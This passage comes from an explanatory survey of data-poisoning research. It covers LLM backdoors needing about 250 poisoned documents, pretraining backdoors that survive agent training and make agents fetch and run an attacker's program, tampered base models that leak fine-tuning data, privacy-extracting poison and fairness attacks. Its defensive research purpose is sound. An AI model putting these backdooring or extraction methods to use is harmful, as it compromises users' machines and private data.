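where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25, and probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent, r is 0.32. Suppose poisoning moves the boundary between the classes a little closer, so that the probabilities become 80 and 20 per cent. The answer stays the same, but r falls to 0.21, a loss of about a third. An accuracy test would find nothing wrong.

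Mehra and colleagues adapted the two-level formula to minimize the average certified radius of one class, and replaced ordinary training with robust training. They made imperceptible changes to images of that class only and left the labels correct. On standard sets of handwritten digits and small colour photographs, the average radius for the class fell by more than 30 per cent. The poison also worked on networks with other designs and on models trained by other robust methods.

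Older poison failed against robust training, so they had to design new poison for it. On the colour photographs, poison made for ordinary training cut an ordinary model's accuracy on the chosen class from 93 per cent to less than 1 per cent. The same poison barely lowered the accuracy of a model trained with random noise, from 88.8 to 88.4 per cent. Training against evasion therefore protected models from poisoners who had not expected it, but much less from one who had.

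The shrunken certificates are still valid for the poisoned model, but an owner who has never seen the clean model cannot tell whether the certified radius is small because of an attack or because the task is hard.

Poisoning can also make a model use more energy and respond more slowly, with little or no loss of accuracy. Cinà, Demontis and colleagues described such an attack in 2022 and called it sponge poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues class such attacks as breaches of availability. Accuracy tests would miss sponge poisoning too, so a customer would also have to measure response time and energy use.

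### How much poison a language model needs

Language models are first trained, in a stage called pretraining, on text that comes largely from the public web, where anyone can publish. Until 2025, researchers measured poison at this stage as a share of the data. In 2024, for example, Zhang and colleagues planted backdoors by poisoning 0.1 per cent of the pretraining text. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), that share is 260 million tokens. If an attack's success depended on the share, larger models would be harder to poison, because they train on more text and an attacker would have to supply more of it.

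Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that earlier researchers had found to make the best use of computing power. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of clean text. They ran every combination three times, which produced 72 models.

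The poisoning was meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and normal text otherwise. Its success was measured by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 after the trigger already meant visibly worse text.

The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every size with 250, and perplexity then rose by more than 200. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text, or about 420,000 tokens. Poisoning 0.1 per cent of the text would have required roughly 600 times as many.

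"Near-constant" is a fair description, though the number of poisoned documents needed did vary. Anthropic, the AI company where some of the authors work, published curves showing how each backdoor developed during training. The two largest models began to produce gibberish after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents and the smallest after about 150 to 250, so the larger models needed fewer, if anything. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution. The rarity of the trigger probably helps too, since additional clean text contains almost nothing that contradicts the planted rule.

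Two further experiments showed the same pattern. In one, Souly and colleagues trained Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, starting halfway through its pretraining, to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended on the number of poisoned examples, whether they made up 0.1 or 5 per cent of the data. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger accompanied them. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples required. The model still refused when the trigger was absent, even when a similar phrase replaced it.

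These results have limits. The largest model in the pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters, and the leading models are much larger. Making a model produce gibberish is easy, and Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to make a model write flawed code or to disable its refusals. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. Anthropic also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any chosen page into the training data, rather than the number of documents needed, because an attacker who could guarantee one page could make it longer.

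Counting documents makes sense for backdoors. When the damage is a general loss of quality, the share of poisoned text matters again. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared language models trained with and without poison, and measured how much worse the poisoned ones predicted clean text. With s for the poisoned share of the training text, they found approximately

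relative increase in perplexity ≈ C · s^a,

where C is a constant. The exponent a was not a whole number, and it drifted with the size of the model and the length of training.

A fractional exponent is surprising because the simplest theory gives a = 2. In that theory, the model's loss on clean text is like the height of a smooth bowl, with the clean model at the bottom. A small share s of poison pushes the model sideways by a distance proportional to s. Near the bottom, height grows with the square of the distance, so the damage grows with s². Halder and colleagues prove that any smooth setting of this kind gives a whole-number exponent, normally 2.

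They then construct a simplified model that breaks the rule, a linear regression on data in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. Training caps the influence of extreme examples to limit the harm from poison, and the best cap depends on how much poison there is. A low cap discards useful information, while a high one lets in more poison. Balancing the two gives a fractional exponent, whose value depends on how much data there is for each feature. Poison spreads thinly over all the features when clean data is plentiful. When each feature has only a few examples, poison leaves most features unaffected, but a single poisoned record can overwhelm the ones it does affect.

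The exponent a strongly affects how much filtering helps. If a developer filters the training text and cuts the poisoned share to a hundredth of what it was, the damage falls to a ten-thousandth when a = 2. In one worked case of the simplified model, a is 1 with plentiful data and 0.5 with scarce data, so the same filtering cuts the damage to a hundredth or a tenth, respectively. Halder and colleagues prove their results for the regression and hypothesize that they extend to language models. Their exponents describe lost quality, so they cannot predict how many documents a backdoor needs.

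### Backdoors that survive later training

After pretraining, developers train a language model further on data they mostly control, to make it follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and use tools. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a backdoor planted in pretraining can survive this further training. Souly and colleagues did not test for this.

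The researchers pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1 per cent was poison. They then trained each model to act as an agent, a system whose output a computer runs as commands. This training used only clean data and had three stages: worked examples, comparisons between better and worse answers, and practice on command-line tasks with a reward for success. The planted behaviour was to fetch and run a program from the attacker's server, which would give the attacker control of the user's machine.

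One of the triggers was a file path containing a certain company's name. Such a path can appear in an ordinary request, so the attacker doesn't have to plant anything at the time of use. With this trigger, the largest agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7 per cent of test prompts. Hu and colleagues use this measure because a deployed agent meets the trigger many times. The average success rate per try could be as low as 8 per cent. With a rare string of symbols as the trigger, the score on the same measure was 10.5 per cent.

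Larger models were more vulnerable. With the file-path trigger, the score rose from 13.1 per cent for the smallest model to 51.9 for the middle one and 92.7 for the largest. All three were trained on the same amount of text and poison, so size alone explains the difference. The form of the poison mattered even more. Documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, as if describing how some system works, produced the 92.7 per cent score, while sample conversations that showed an assistant following the rule produced 3.2 per cent. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training overwrites a habit of responding in a certain way more easily than it corrects something the model has learned as a fact.

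The poisoning had almost no effect on the models' results in ordinary tests. On general benchmarks, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent and the clean one 58.3 per cent. On prompts without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the malicious command in at most 0.06 per cent of tries.

Nobody has yet measured how much poison a reliable agent backdoor needs as models grow, so the two studies together do not show that 250 documents can hijack an agent. In the study by Hu and colleagues, a share of 0.1 per cent meant roughly 500,000 documents. When they cut the poison to 2,500 documents, or 0.0005 per cent of the text, the backdoor activated on 1.4 per cent of prompts. The exact figures mean little, because that run used the weaker symbol trigger and was not repeated, and a run with twenty times as much poison scored lower, at 0.8 per cent. The low-dose runs do show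 that a trace of the backdoor can survive clean training.

### Defences before, during and after training

Before training, a defender can control who may change the data, keep a log of who did, and remove suspicious records. Nelson and colleagues proposed an early removal method that trains the model with and without each record and drops the records that lower accuracy. This method suits indiscriminate attacks but would usually miss a backdoor record, which barely changes accuracy.

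Other detection methods look for records that differ from the rest of their class. Attackers can try to evade them with poison that blends in, but such poison tends to be weaker. Some poison is still both effective and hard to detect. Severi and colleagues poisoned malware classifiers with correctly labelled examples that two well-known detection methods failed to catch.

Filtering is harder for language models because a small number of poisoned documents may be enough to corrupt them. If 250 are enough and the attacker publishes 2,500, a filter that catches 90 per cent still lets through the 250 needed. Poison written in ordinary prose, like the kind Hu and colleagues used, is also hard to detect.

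During training, a defender can limit how far any record moves the model. One approach ignores the records the model fits worst at each step, assuming that many are poison. Another caps the adjustment each record can cause, a technique Hong and colleagues borrowed from differential privacy. The lender can use these methods only if it runs the training itself.

After training, a defender can search the model for a backdoor. Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019, looks for the smallest change that makes the model classify inputs of one class as another. Making a clean image classifier label dogs as parrots takes scattered changes across most of the picture, but a small patch is enough for a backdoored one, and that patch will resemble the trigger. The defender can then retrain the model on correctly labeled images that contain the trigger.

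Tang and colleagues showed that an attacker who knows about Neural Cleanse can evade it. They added training images that carried the trigger but had correct labels, so the model learned a more complicated rule and Neural Cleanse's search no longer recovered the trigger cleanly. Triggers that vary between inputs are also hard to recover, because most search methods assume a fixed pattern. Cinà and colleagues complain that few researchers test poisoning defences against adaptive attacks like these, which are designed with the defence in mind.

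A deeper obstacle, as Khaddaj and colleagues showed, is that nothing distinguishes a backdoor from a natural pattern in the data without some assumption about the attack. People who ask for exactly 7,777 dollars may really repay their loans, and the lender cannot check this from its records if the attacker wrote the relevant ones. Khaddaj and colleagues therefore assume that the backdoor is the strongest pattern in the data, which lets them find it and remove the records behind it.

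Vassilev and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that most backdoor defences were built for image classifiers and fixed triggers. For agents, Hu and colleagues favour checking the model's actions over searching for the poison. A developer can run the agent in isolation, give it few permissions, and require a person to approve risky commands. This helps when the harmful act is recognisable, but it would not help the lender, because approving a loan is a normal action for its backdoored model.

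### Certificates from voting

An adaptive attacker can defeat a valid proof only by exceeding its stated limits. Deep Partition Aggregation, one of the certified defences that Vassilev and colleagues list, bases its proof on vote counts. The defender splits the training records into separate shares, trains one sub-model on each, and has the sub-models vote on every application.

Suppose 620 of 1,000 sub-models vote to approve an application and 380 vote to refuse it. Each poisoned record an attacker adds lands in one share, so it can corrupt only one sub-model and switch one vote. Each switch moves a vote from the leading side to the other, which narrows the margin of 240 by two. After 119 switches the vote is still 501 to 499, so the decision withstands 119 added records, whatever they contain. A 120th could produce a tie, and the outcome would then depend on the tie-breaking rule. In general,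 a decision is safe from k added records if the winning margin is greater than 2k.

The argument requires each record's share to depend only on that record's contents. If the defender assigned records to shares in order, one insertion could move all the later records to different shares and affect every sub-model. Training must also produce the same sub-model from the same share, so the defender fixes any random choices in advance.

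The number also depends on what counts as one change. Replacing a record can switch two votes, because it removes the old record from one share and may add the new one to another. Under the lender's earlier definition of poisoning, in which the attacker replaces records, the same vote is guaranteed to withstand 59 replacements.

The proof pessimistically assumes that one bad record always gives the attacker control of a sub-model. It covers targeted attacks and backdoors as well as indiscriminate ones, because it doesn't depend on the attacker's goal. If 119 sub-models learn to approve any request for 7,777 dollars, they still cast only 119 votes. The proof doesn't cover an applicant who alters an application to sway the clean sub-models. BagFlip, another method on the list, adds random noise to both training records and inputs to certify against the two kinds of change together.

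Each certificate covers one decision. If an application wins by 505 votes to 495, the decision withstands only four added records, and an attacker would look for such close cases.

Voting is hard to apply to language models. If the training text were split into 1,000 shares and each of 250 poisoned documents landed in a different one, they could switch 250 of the 1,000 votes, so only decisions with more than 750 votes would be safe. Each sub-model would have read a thousandth of the text and would write badly, and there is no obvious way to take a majority vote on an essay. A method called FCert does certify text classification for systems that learn a task from a few examples.

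The lender would have trouble as well, because dividing 10,000 records among 1,000 sub-models leaves ten for each, too few to learn much about lending. With 20 sub-models, each gets 500 records, but even a unanimous vote then withstands only nine added records. The problem is worst for the minority, because if 500 minority records are divided at random among 1,000 sub-models, about 600 sub-models will get none.

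## How poisoning exposes private training data

A voting certificate limits how far poisoned records can push a decision, but it doesn't limit what the decision reveals about other people's records. An attacker who supplies some of the lender's data may want to learn about those records. An employer, for instance, might want to know whether a job applicant has ever borrowed from the lender.

Computer systems usually separate permission to write from permission to read, so someone who can only add records should learn nothing about existing ones. Training weakens this separation because it combines all the records into one set of parameters, and each record's effect on the result depends on the others. Cryptography has a similar problem, in which an attacker who can alter an encrypted message on its way to the recipient can sometimes use that ability to decrypt it.

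### How added records make another record stand out

*Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) extends the guessing game that defines membership inference by letting the attacker contribute poisoned records to the training data before the lender trains its model, with or without the target's record. Poisoning helps only if it widens the difference between the two possible models. Adding many copies of the target's own record narrows it, because the model then fits that record well whether or not the lender ever had it.

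Suppose the lender uses a very simple model, which approves an application when most of the five most similar past borrowers repaid, and suppose the job applicant repaid if she borrowed. The employer adds four records with her exact details, two marked as repaid and two as defaulted, and a fifth with almost the same details, marked as defaulted. If her own record is in the data, it and the four exact copies are the five closest matches, and the model approves because three of them are marked as repaid. If it isn't, the near match takes the fifth place, and the model refuses because three are marked as defaulted. The employer can therefore tell from one query with her details whether her record is in the data, provided no other borrower resembles her that closely. Tramèr and colleagues prove that this attack always succeeds on models of this kind, and that for some records an attacker without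 poison could do no better than guess.

A neural network's output rarely depends on a single training record, so the researchers added several copies of the target with the same wrong label. These copies push the network towards the wrong label, which makes the correctly labelled record, if present, an outlier with a large effect on training. For one photograph of a ship, networks trained without poison gave the right label a confidence of at least 99.98 per cent, whether or not they had trained on the photograph. With 16 mislabelled copies added, networks that had not trained on the correctly labelled photograph gave the right label a confidence of at most 2.4 per cent, while those that had gave it up to 28.5 per cent. A confidence above 2.4 per cent therefore revealed that the photograph was in the training data.

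### The founding experiments

Tramèr and colleagues tested the method on 250 randomly chosen target photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. They trained 128 networks, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images plus the poison. They attacked each network in turn, using the others to estimate how confident it would be about each target if its half had or had not included that photograph. They set the attack to wrongly identify only one absent photograph in a thousand as present. Without poison, it identified 7 per cent of the photographs that were present. With eight mislabelled copies of each target, it identified 59 per cent. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, poison raised the figure from 22 to 69 per cent.

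The copies had to share one wrong label. Using four copies with four different labels made the cautious attack weaker than using no poison. The attacker could use a similar-looking photograph instead of the exact one, which cut the success rate by a factor of less than 1.6. Attacking all 250 targets at once lowered the networks' accuracy from 92 to 88 per cent. An owner might notice that drop, but eight bad records aimed at one person would be much harder to spot.

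Poisoning can also reveal facts about a person whom the attacker knows to be in the training data. Using census records, the researchers tried to infer people's sex from the rest of their record. They added 16 copies of each target's record with the wrong income label, half listed as male and half as female. At the same rate of false alarms, this attack identified 30 per cent of the women, while an earlier attack without poisoning identified 1 per cent and did worse than guessing from patterns in the population.

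In the language model attack, the attacker tried to guess a six-digit secret that followed a known passage of text, ranking all million possible numbers by the probability the model assigned them. Without poison, the median secret took 9,018 guesses. The median fell to 230 when the attacker chose an unusual passage to precede the secret and planted 64 copies of that passage followed by zeros. Being able to choose what someone writes just before a secret is a strong assumption. Without that ability, the planted copies reduced the number of guesses by a factor of only about 3.5.

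Chase, Ghosh and Mahloujifar (2021), in *Property Inference from Poisoning*, had already used poisoned data to learn a statistic of the whole training set. Suppose a rival wants to know whether 5 or 10 per cent of the lender's 10,000 borrowers come from a certain district, and knows that about 80 per cent of people there repay. The rival adds 400 records from the district, all marked as defaults. If the district has 500 real borrowers, 400 repaid and 100 defaulted, so the added records raise the defaults to 500 and the model refuses typical applicants from there. If it has 1,000, the 800 who repaid outnumber the 600 defaults and the model approves them. The rival can therefore find out which share is right by submitting a typical application from the district and seeing whether the model approves it.

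Chase and colleagues proved that an attack based on this principle succeeds whenever the training method generalises well. In their experiments the attacker saw only the model's final decisions. With 9 to 10 per cent of the data poisoned, the attack was right about the race and sex ratios in census data, and about how many of the emails used to train a spam filter were negative in tone, more than 90 per cent of the time. It also worked on a random feature that the researchers had invented, which was unrelated to the model's task. An earlier attack that could inspect every parameter, but could not poison the data, did barely better than chance on that feature. A tenth of the data is far more than eight records, so a business partner is better placed to carry out this attack than a stranger.

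### Language models and tampered base models

All the attacks on individual records required the attacker to already know either most of the record or the text around the secret. Two studies of language models, from 2025 and 2026, describe attacks that don't require this knowledge.

In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) consider a company that fine-tunes a chat model on questions and answers from its users. The attacker is a user who wants to obtain other users' questions and knows only their general subject. Each poisoned example pairs a request for a question on a topic, such as matrices, with a question the attacker supplied. Unlike the mislabelled photographs, which made one record stand out, these examples teach the model to recite questions in general, including those from other users.

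Without poisoning, an attacker could recover 2.38 per cent of other users' questions almost word for word from a model with 14 billion parameters. Adding 50 such examples to 5,040 unpoisoned ones raised that share to 8.84 per cent, which was among the largest gains. The smallest gain across the eight combinations of model and dataset was from 1.19 to 1.28 per cent, with 100 poisoned examples. The questions were mathematics and coding problems from public datasets, so the study measures how well an attacker can copy training text but did not expose any private information.

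The supplier of the base model is better placed than any user to extract private training data. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which the supplier trains the model before release to obey a secret instruction to repeat a question from its training data that begins with a given word. After a developer fine-tunes the model on private data, the same instruction makes it repeat questions from that data, which the supplier has never seen. The supplier recovered up to 76.3 per cent of 5,000 private questions word for word, and 94.9 per cent when it knew which words the questions began with. The tampered models did as well as clean ones on general tests, and longer fine-tuning made the leak worse. The attack relies on fine-tuning software that trains the model to predict the questions as well as the answers, which some popular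 tools do by default.

When Furukawa and Oprea tried this backdoor, it recovered between 0.22 and 4.52 per cent of the questions, always less than their own poison did. They used different data from Zhang and colleagues, and three passes of fine-tuning instead of five. With differences this large, neither study gives a usable estimate of how much a real product would leak.

In *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026) targeted more sensitive data, using made-up social security and card numbers. Their attacker still has to know the sentence that leads up to the number, but not the number. The attacker adds about 100 decoys, each with the same sentence and a random number, and arranges for training to make the decoys *less* likely. This leaves the true number as the one likely completion. A participant in joint training can do this by reversing the training step for the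 decoys. Someone who can only contribute data has to put a specially computed string of tokens in front of each decoy, so that ordinary training has nearly the same effect.

With the data-only version, the poisoned models gave the true number a probability above one half for 54 to 100 of the 100 targeted secrets. Without poison, no model did so for more than one secret. The conditions favoured the attacker, who had a stand-in model of the same design as the victim's. The victim also trained its model for 20 passes over the data, which encourages memorisation.

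### Predicting which attacks help each other

The person who poisons a model need not be the one who later queries it, and could sell that opportunity to somebody else. In June 2026 Duddu and colleagues published a framework for predicting when one attacker's work helps another's. Aalto SSG, a research group, says in its blog post *Deployment Concerns for ML Systems* (2026) that its earlier work had treated attackers as independent.

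The framework lists three things that poisoning can increase. The first is the tail of the training data, meaning the rare records that resemble few others and that models tend to memorise. The second is the difference between datasets, such as the difference in a model's behaviour between records it was trained on and records it wasn't. The third is the difference in the model's behaviour between groups of people. Duddu and colleagues collected published evidence on how an increase in each affects later attacks. Blank cells mean they found no evidence.

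| Later attack or harm | Longer tail | Datasets easier to tell apart | Groups easier to tell apart | Predicted effect of poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Helps | | | Helps |
| Membership inference | Helps | Helps | | Helps |
| Inferring a hidden attribute | Helps | | Helps | Helps |
| Property inference | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Reconstructing records | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |
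| Discrimination | Helps | | Helps | Helps |
| Copying the model | Hinders | | | Hinders |

One can predict whether two attackers have a reason to work together only if the earlier attack changes a factor that the later one depends on. If the earlier attack raises that factor, they have that reason when the rise makes the later attack more effective, but not when it makes the later attack less effective.

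Six of the seven rows describe combinations that other researchers had already demonstrated, so they show only that the table fits known results. Nobody had tried the remaining combination, poisoning with model copying. To copy a model, an attacker sends it many inputs and trains a new model on its answers. Duddu and colleagues expected poisoning to hinder copying, because a copy learns rare records badly.

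To test how poisoning affects model copying, researchers planted backdoors in image classifiers, with a small white patch as the trigger, and copied the classifiers using up to 25,000 queries. On CIFAR-100, a copy of the clean classifier agreed with the original on 67 per cent of test images, compared with only 40 per cent for a copy of the most lightly poisoned classifier. On CIFAR-10, agreement fell from 90 to 84 per cent, and with only 2,500 queries poisoning made little difference.

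The result matches the prediction but is weak evidence for the explanation. Poisoning also cut the CIFAR-100 classifier's own accuracy from 62 to 34 per cent, and a classifier that is usually wrong may be hard to imitate for reasons unrelated to rare records. The copy was about as accurate as its poisoned original. A competent attacker would have planted the backdoor without such a large loss of accuracy. The poisoned share of the data is also uncertain, because it is 0.05 to 0.2 per cent in the paper's text but 5 to 20 per cent in its table of results.

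A companion table covers attacks on finished models, where one attacker may learn something useful to another, such as the make-up of the training data or a working copy of the model. Duddu and colleagues tested four of its predictions and confirmed them all, though the effects varied widely in size. In one test, an attacker had to tell whether 45 or 55 per cent of the faces in a training set were male. The attacker was right 70 per cent of the time using independently trained models for comparison, and at least 98 per cent of the time using copies of the target. Reconstructed training records helped membership inference much less. On one dataset they raised the share of members found from 1.5 to 3.5 per cent at best, and the gain shrank when the attacker used more of them. The tables predict only the direction of an effect, and Duddu and colleagues call their method a heuristic based on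 correlations.

### Defences against the combined attack

Removing poisoned examples before training would stop most of these attacks, but such examples can look ordinary. Furukawa and Oprea tried four filters on their poisoned examples. The best filter overall caught 39 per cent of them, and most of the examples it flagged were not poisoned.

Cryptography doesn't prevent poisoning either. Secure multiparty computation lets several lenders train a model together without showing one another their records. It guarantees that they compute the agreed model and reveal nothing else, but each lender can still choose what data to put in. Tramèr and colleagues simulated a dishonest partner who supplied half the training images and gave them all the same label. At a false-positive rate of one in a thousand, the partner could identify 16 per cent of the other side's images, up from 9 per cent without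 poisoning.

A more direct defence limits how much any one record can affect training, since mislabelled poison works by increasing the target record's effect. Tramèr and colleagues capped each record's loss. Under a moderate cap, adding more than one mislabelled copy weakened the attack, though membership inference without poison remained effective. A severe cap brought membership inference without poison close to chance but lowered the model's accuracy from 91 to 87 per cent, and poison could still triple the attack's success.

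Differential privacy turns the same idea into a proof, one that poisoned records cannot loosen. For membership inference the formula becomes

share of members found ≤ e^ε · (share of non-members wrongly accused) + δ.

If a model is trained with differential privacy at ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an attack that wrongly labels one non-member in a thousand as a member can correctly identify at most 0.27 per cent of the members, whatever data the attacker adds to the training set. Tramèr and colleagues identified 59 per cent, which is 590 times that error rate and would be possible only with ε of at least about 6.4, the natural logarithm of 590. A developer who chooses ε = 8 to keep more accuracy has no guarantee that an attack that strong will fail.

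Al Mamun and colleagues' results don't support their claim to get past differential privacy. Training with differential privacy stopped their poisoned model from producing the secret. They then ranked candidate numbers by how sharply the model's loss rose when they changed a few digits. The true number came first only in runs with so little noise that the paper lists ε as infinite, which means no privacy guarantee. At ε = 10, the true number scored below the average candidate.

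The main difficulty with differential privacy is lost accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues used it to fine-tune a tampered model, almost nothing could be recovered through the backdoor, but the model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 14 per cent to 1.2 per cent at ε = 4, and was only 4.6 per cent even at ε = 100. Differential privacy also doesn't hide totals, so it doesn't stop a rival from learning a district's share of the lender's business.

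Developers of language models can take some less demanding measures that give partial protection. They can get their base model from a supplier they trust, which protects against tampering but not against dishonest users. They can also train the model to predict only the answers. Furukawa and Oprea found that this reduced the leakage of questions, although poisoning still increased it in most of their tests.

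### Whether privacy audits understate the risk

Auditors commonly test privacy by running membership inference on a model, or by planting artificial records, called canaries, and checking whether the model reveals them. An audit done on clean training data can be badly wrong if an attacker can add to the data later. Tramèr and colleagues tested the 5 per cent of photographs that were hardest to identify without poison. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the ordinary attack identified 0.1 per cent of them, no better than chance, so an auditor would have judged them safe. With four mislabelled copies of each added to the training data, the attack identified 43 per cent. The ordinary attack already identified 73 per cent of the easiest photographs, and poisoning hardly changed that.

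This suggests that auditors can better estimate an ordinary borrower's risk by measuring how much deliberately unusual canaries leak, rather than typical ones, because poison can turn an ordinary record into an outlier. The evidence comes from small image classifiers, and an auditor who tries one kind of poison may miss a worse one. The ordinary audit remains adequate for a model whose training data outsiders cannot tamper with.

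Auditing the finished model instead, after any poisoning, would catch an attack on everybody but would probably miss an attack on one person, because poisoning in the experiments did not change the exposure of untargeted photographs. An auditor who checks 1,000 of the lender's 10,000 borrowers at random has a one in ten chance of including the job applicant.

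## How poisoning makes a model treat groups unequally

A poisoner can also target a whole group of people. Suppose the lender trains its model on its loan officers' 10,000 past decisions, each labelled "approve" or "refuse", and the model approves each group at the rate in those records. The officers approved 5,700 of the 9,500 majority applicants and 225 of the 500 minority applicants. An attacker then changes 100 of those 225 approvals to refusals. Only 1 per cent of all labels change, but the minority's approval rate falls from 45 to 25 per cent, and the gap between the groups widens from 15 to 35 percentage points.

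The same 100 changes among the majority would lower its approval rate only from 60 to 58.9 per cent. Lowering it by 20 points would take 1,900 changes. Overall accuracy falls by at most one percentage point, because the minority makes up 5 per cent of applicants and only a fifth of them get a different decision. Chance alone can move accuracy by almost as much on the lender's test of 2,000 applications. The wider gap may be all the attacker wants, or it may help someone else infer people's hidden attributes, as Duddu and colleagues point out.

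### When a small group is a cheap target

The example assumes that the model learns a separate rule for the minority. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) proved that such models are vulnerable to poisoning. They considered n records divided among k separate subpopulations, and a learning method that gives each subpopulation the most common label among its own records. The smallest subpopulation has at most n/k records, so an attacker can at least tie the vote by adding n/k records with the opposite label. No defence can rule out this attack as long as the method decides for each subpopulation separately. Nearest-neighbour methods do this, and some evidence suggests that neural networks do too.

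Many models use what they learn from one group to classify others, which protects some groups from poisoning. In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) attacked 2,736 subgroups in Adult, a standard set of US census records on income. They counted how many poisoned records it took to make a linear model misclassify half of each subgroup. The subgroup's size did not predict this number. A better predictor was how much worse a model had to fit the clean data to misclassify the subgroup. For example, if minority applicants have the same recorded features as majority applicants, a model cannot reject them without rejecting the others too, so the majority's clean records make the attack harder.

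Poisoning can also do little harm to a group because the group is small, though this depends on the model. *Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) reports 1,626 poisoning experiments that flipped a fixed share of a subgroup's labels, often two-thirds. In one set, classifiers built on the language model BERT judged whether online comments were toxic. The smallest subgroups lost 4 points of accuracy on average, while one with 5,541 comments lost 79. On a subgroup of 314 harmless comments about Buddhists, the smallest classifier lost 2 points and a larger one lost 82. Gupta and colleagues attribute the difference between classifiers to larger models' greater capacity to memorise what is peculiar to a small group.

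The damage also depends on whether group membership is explicitly recorded in the data. In the Adult dataset, where it is, a subgroup with 3 per cent of the records lost up to 80 points. In photographs of celebrities, where the model had to infer traits such as age, the largest loss was about 25 points. The easiest target is therefore a group that makes up a small share of the data but is numerous and distinct enough for the model to learn a rule about it.

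### How attackers choose the poison

Jagielski and colleagues assumed an attacker who can only add records and has never seen the victim's data, but has similar data. The attacker takes records from the chosen subgroup, mislabels them and adds them to the training set. When the researchers added twice as many poisoned records as the subgroup had genuine ones, accuracy for Black women who had finished high school fell from 91.4 to 76.7 per cent on the Adult dataset.

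They also attacked a model that guesses sex from photographs. Its accuracy for people over 60 in a category covering Latino and Middle Eastern faces fell from 100 to 60 per cent, while its accuracy for white people aged 30 to 45 fell by 15.2 points. Such round figures suggest that the test set had very few photographs of the older group. The model's only input was pixels, so withholding people's recorded group does not prevent the attack.

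Clusters that an algorithm had found in the data were easier targets than demographic groups. In a larger model for the same task, adding 29 poisoned photographs to 7,000 clean ones raised the error rate in one cluster by 50 percentage points. Accuracy fell by an average of 38.5 points in the five worst-hit clusters and by 2.9 points for everyone else. The attack also worked on a BERT model that judged film reviews. With the largest amount of poison, accuracy fell by 30.3 points in the five worst-hit clusters and by at most one point elsewhere. These models are classifiers, so we cannot infer from the results how much poison would make a chatbot write less favourably about one group.

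The attack in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* targets the gap itself. It uses the two-level problem with this score for the trained model f:

G(f) = Σ over minority applicants of loss(f(x), "approve") + (p/m) · Σ over majority applicants of loss(f(x), "refuse").

Here p and m are the numbers of minority and majority applicants in a separate set that the attacker holds, and the factor p/m keeps the larger group from dominating. The loss is high when the model's answer differs from the one in the formula, so G rises as the model refuses minority applicants and approves majority applicants, whatever their merits. The attacker takes an ordinary record, flips its label, and adjusts its other entries step by step to raise G.

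The researchers tested the method on artificial data and on COMPAS, a set of 6,167 records of offenders in Broward County, Florida, used to predict who will be rearrested within two years. On both, the method widened the gap between groups far more than poison designed only to cause errors. Poison designed on a stand-in model also worked, but once it exceeded about 20 per cent of the data, its effects became erratic and accuracy fell sharply. Poison made for logistic regression, a simple linear model, also worked well on several other kinds of model but only weakly on decision trees.

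On the artificial data, the attack widened the gap mainly by making the model wrongly approve people in the favoured group. Wrongful refusals in the other group fell, so anyone monitoring only those refusals would have seen an improvement.

*Adversarial Bias* describes an attack that works on decision trees. The attacker adds records whose label depends only on the group, favourable for the advantaged group and unfavourable for the other. At each step, the attacker picks people whom a stand-in model currently labels the opposite way, then retrains the stand-in. With unlimited poisoned records, naive Bayes, a simple type of classifier, provably ends up deciding by group alone.

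In the main comparison, the attacker added as many poisoned records as there were clean ones. On a set of German credit records, this widened the gap in favourable predictions between men and women by 78 points for logistic regression, but it also lowered accuracy by 23.5 points. Across all twelve combinations of model and dataset, accuracy fell by 4 to 42 points. An ordinary accuracy test would usually expose an attack with this much poisoned data, so any claim that the attack stays hidden has to rest on results with fewer poisoned records.

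### Why training for fairness can increase the damage

*On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* found that requiring equal treatment during training, which a lender might try as a defense against such attacks, made models easier to damage. The researchers trained logistic regression models on COMPAS under equalized odds, which limits how much the groups' error rates can differ for each true outcome. They allowed differences on the training data of up to 10 percentage points, up to 1 point, or none.

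The attacker then added poisoned records equal in number to 10 per cent of the clean data. In the weaker version of the attack, called adversarial sampling, the attacker could only choose genuine records and could not change their labels. A broker could do this to the lender by forwarding some customers' files and withholding others. The table gives accuracy in per cent and the gap in percentage points, both averaged over 100 runs. The gap is the larger of the two differences in error rates.

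| Gap allowed on training data | Accuracy, clean training | Accuracy, poisoned | Gap on new data, clean training | Gap on new data, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 93.7 | 87.6 | 21 | 26 |
| 10 points | 94.0 | 80.6 | 11 | 29 |
| 1 point | 93.5 | 73.1 | 6 | 37 |
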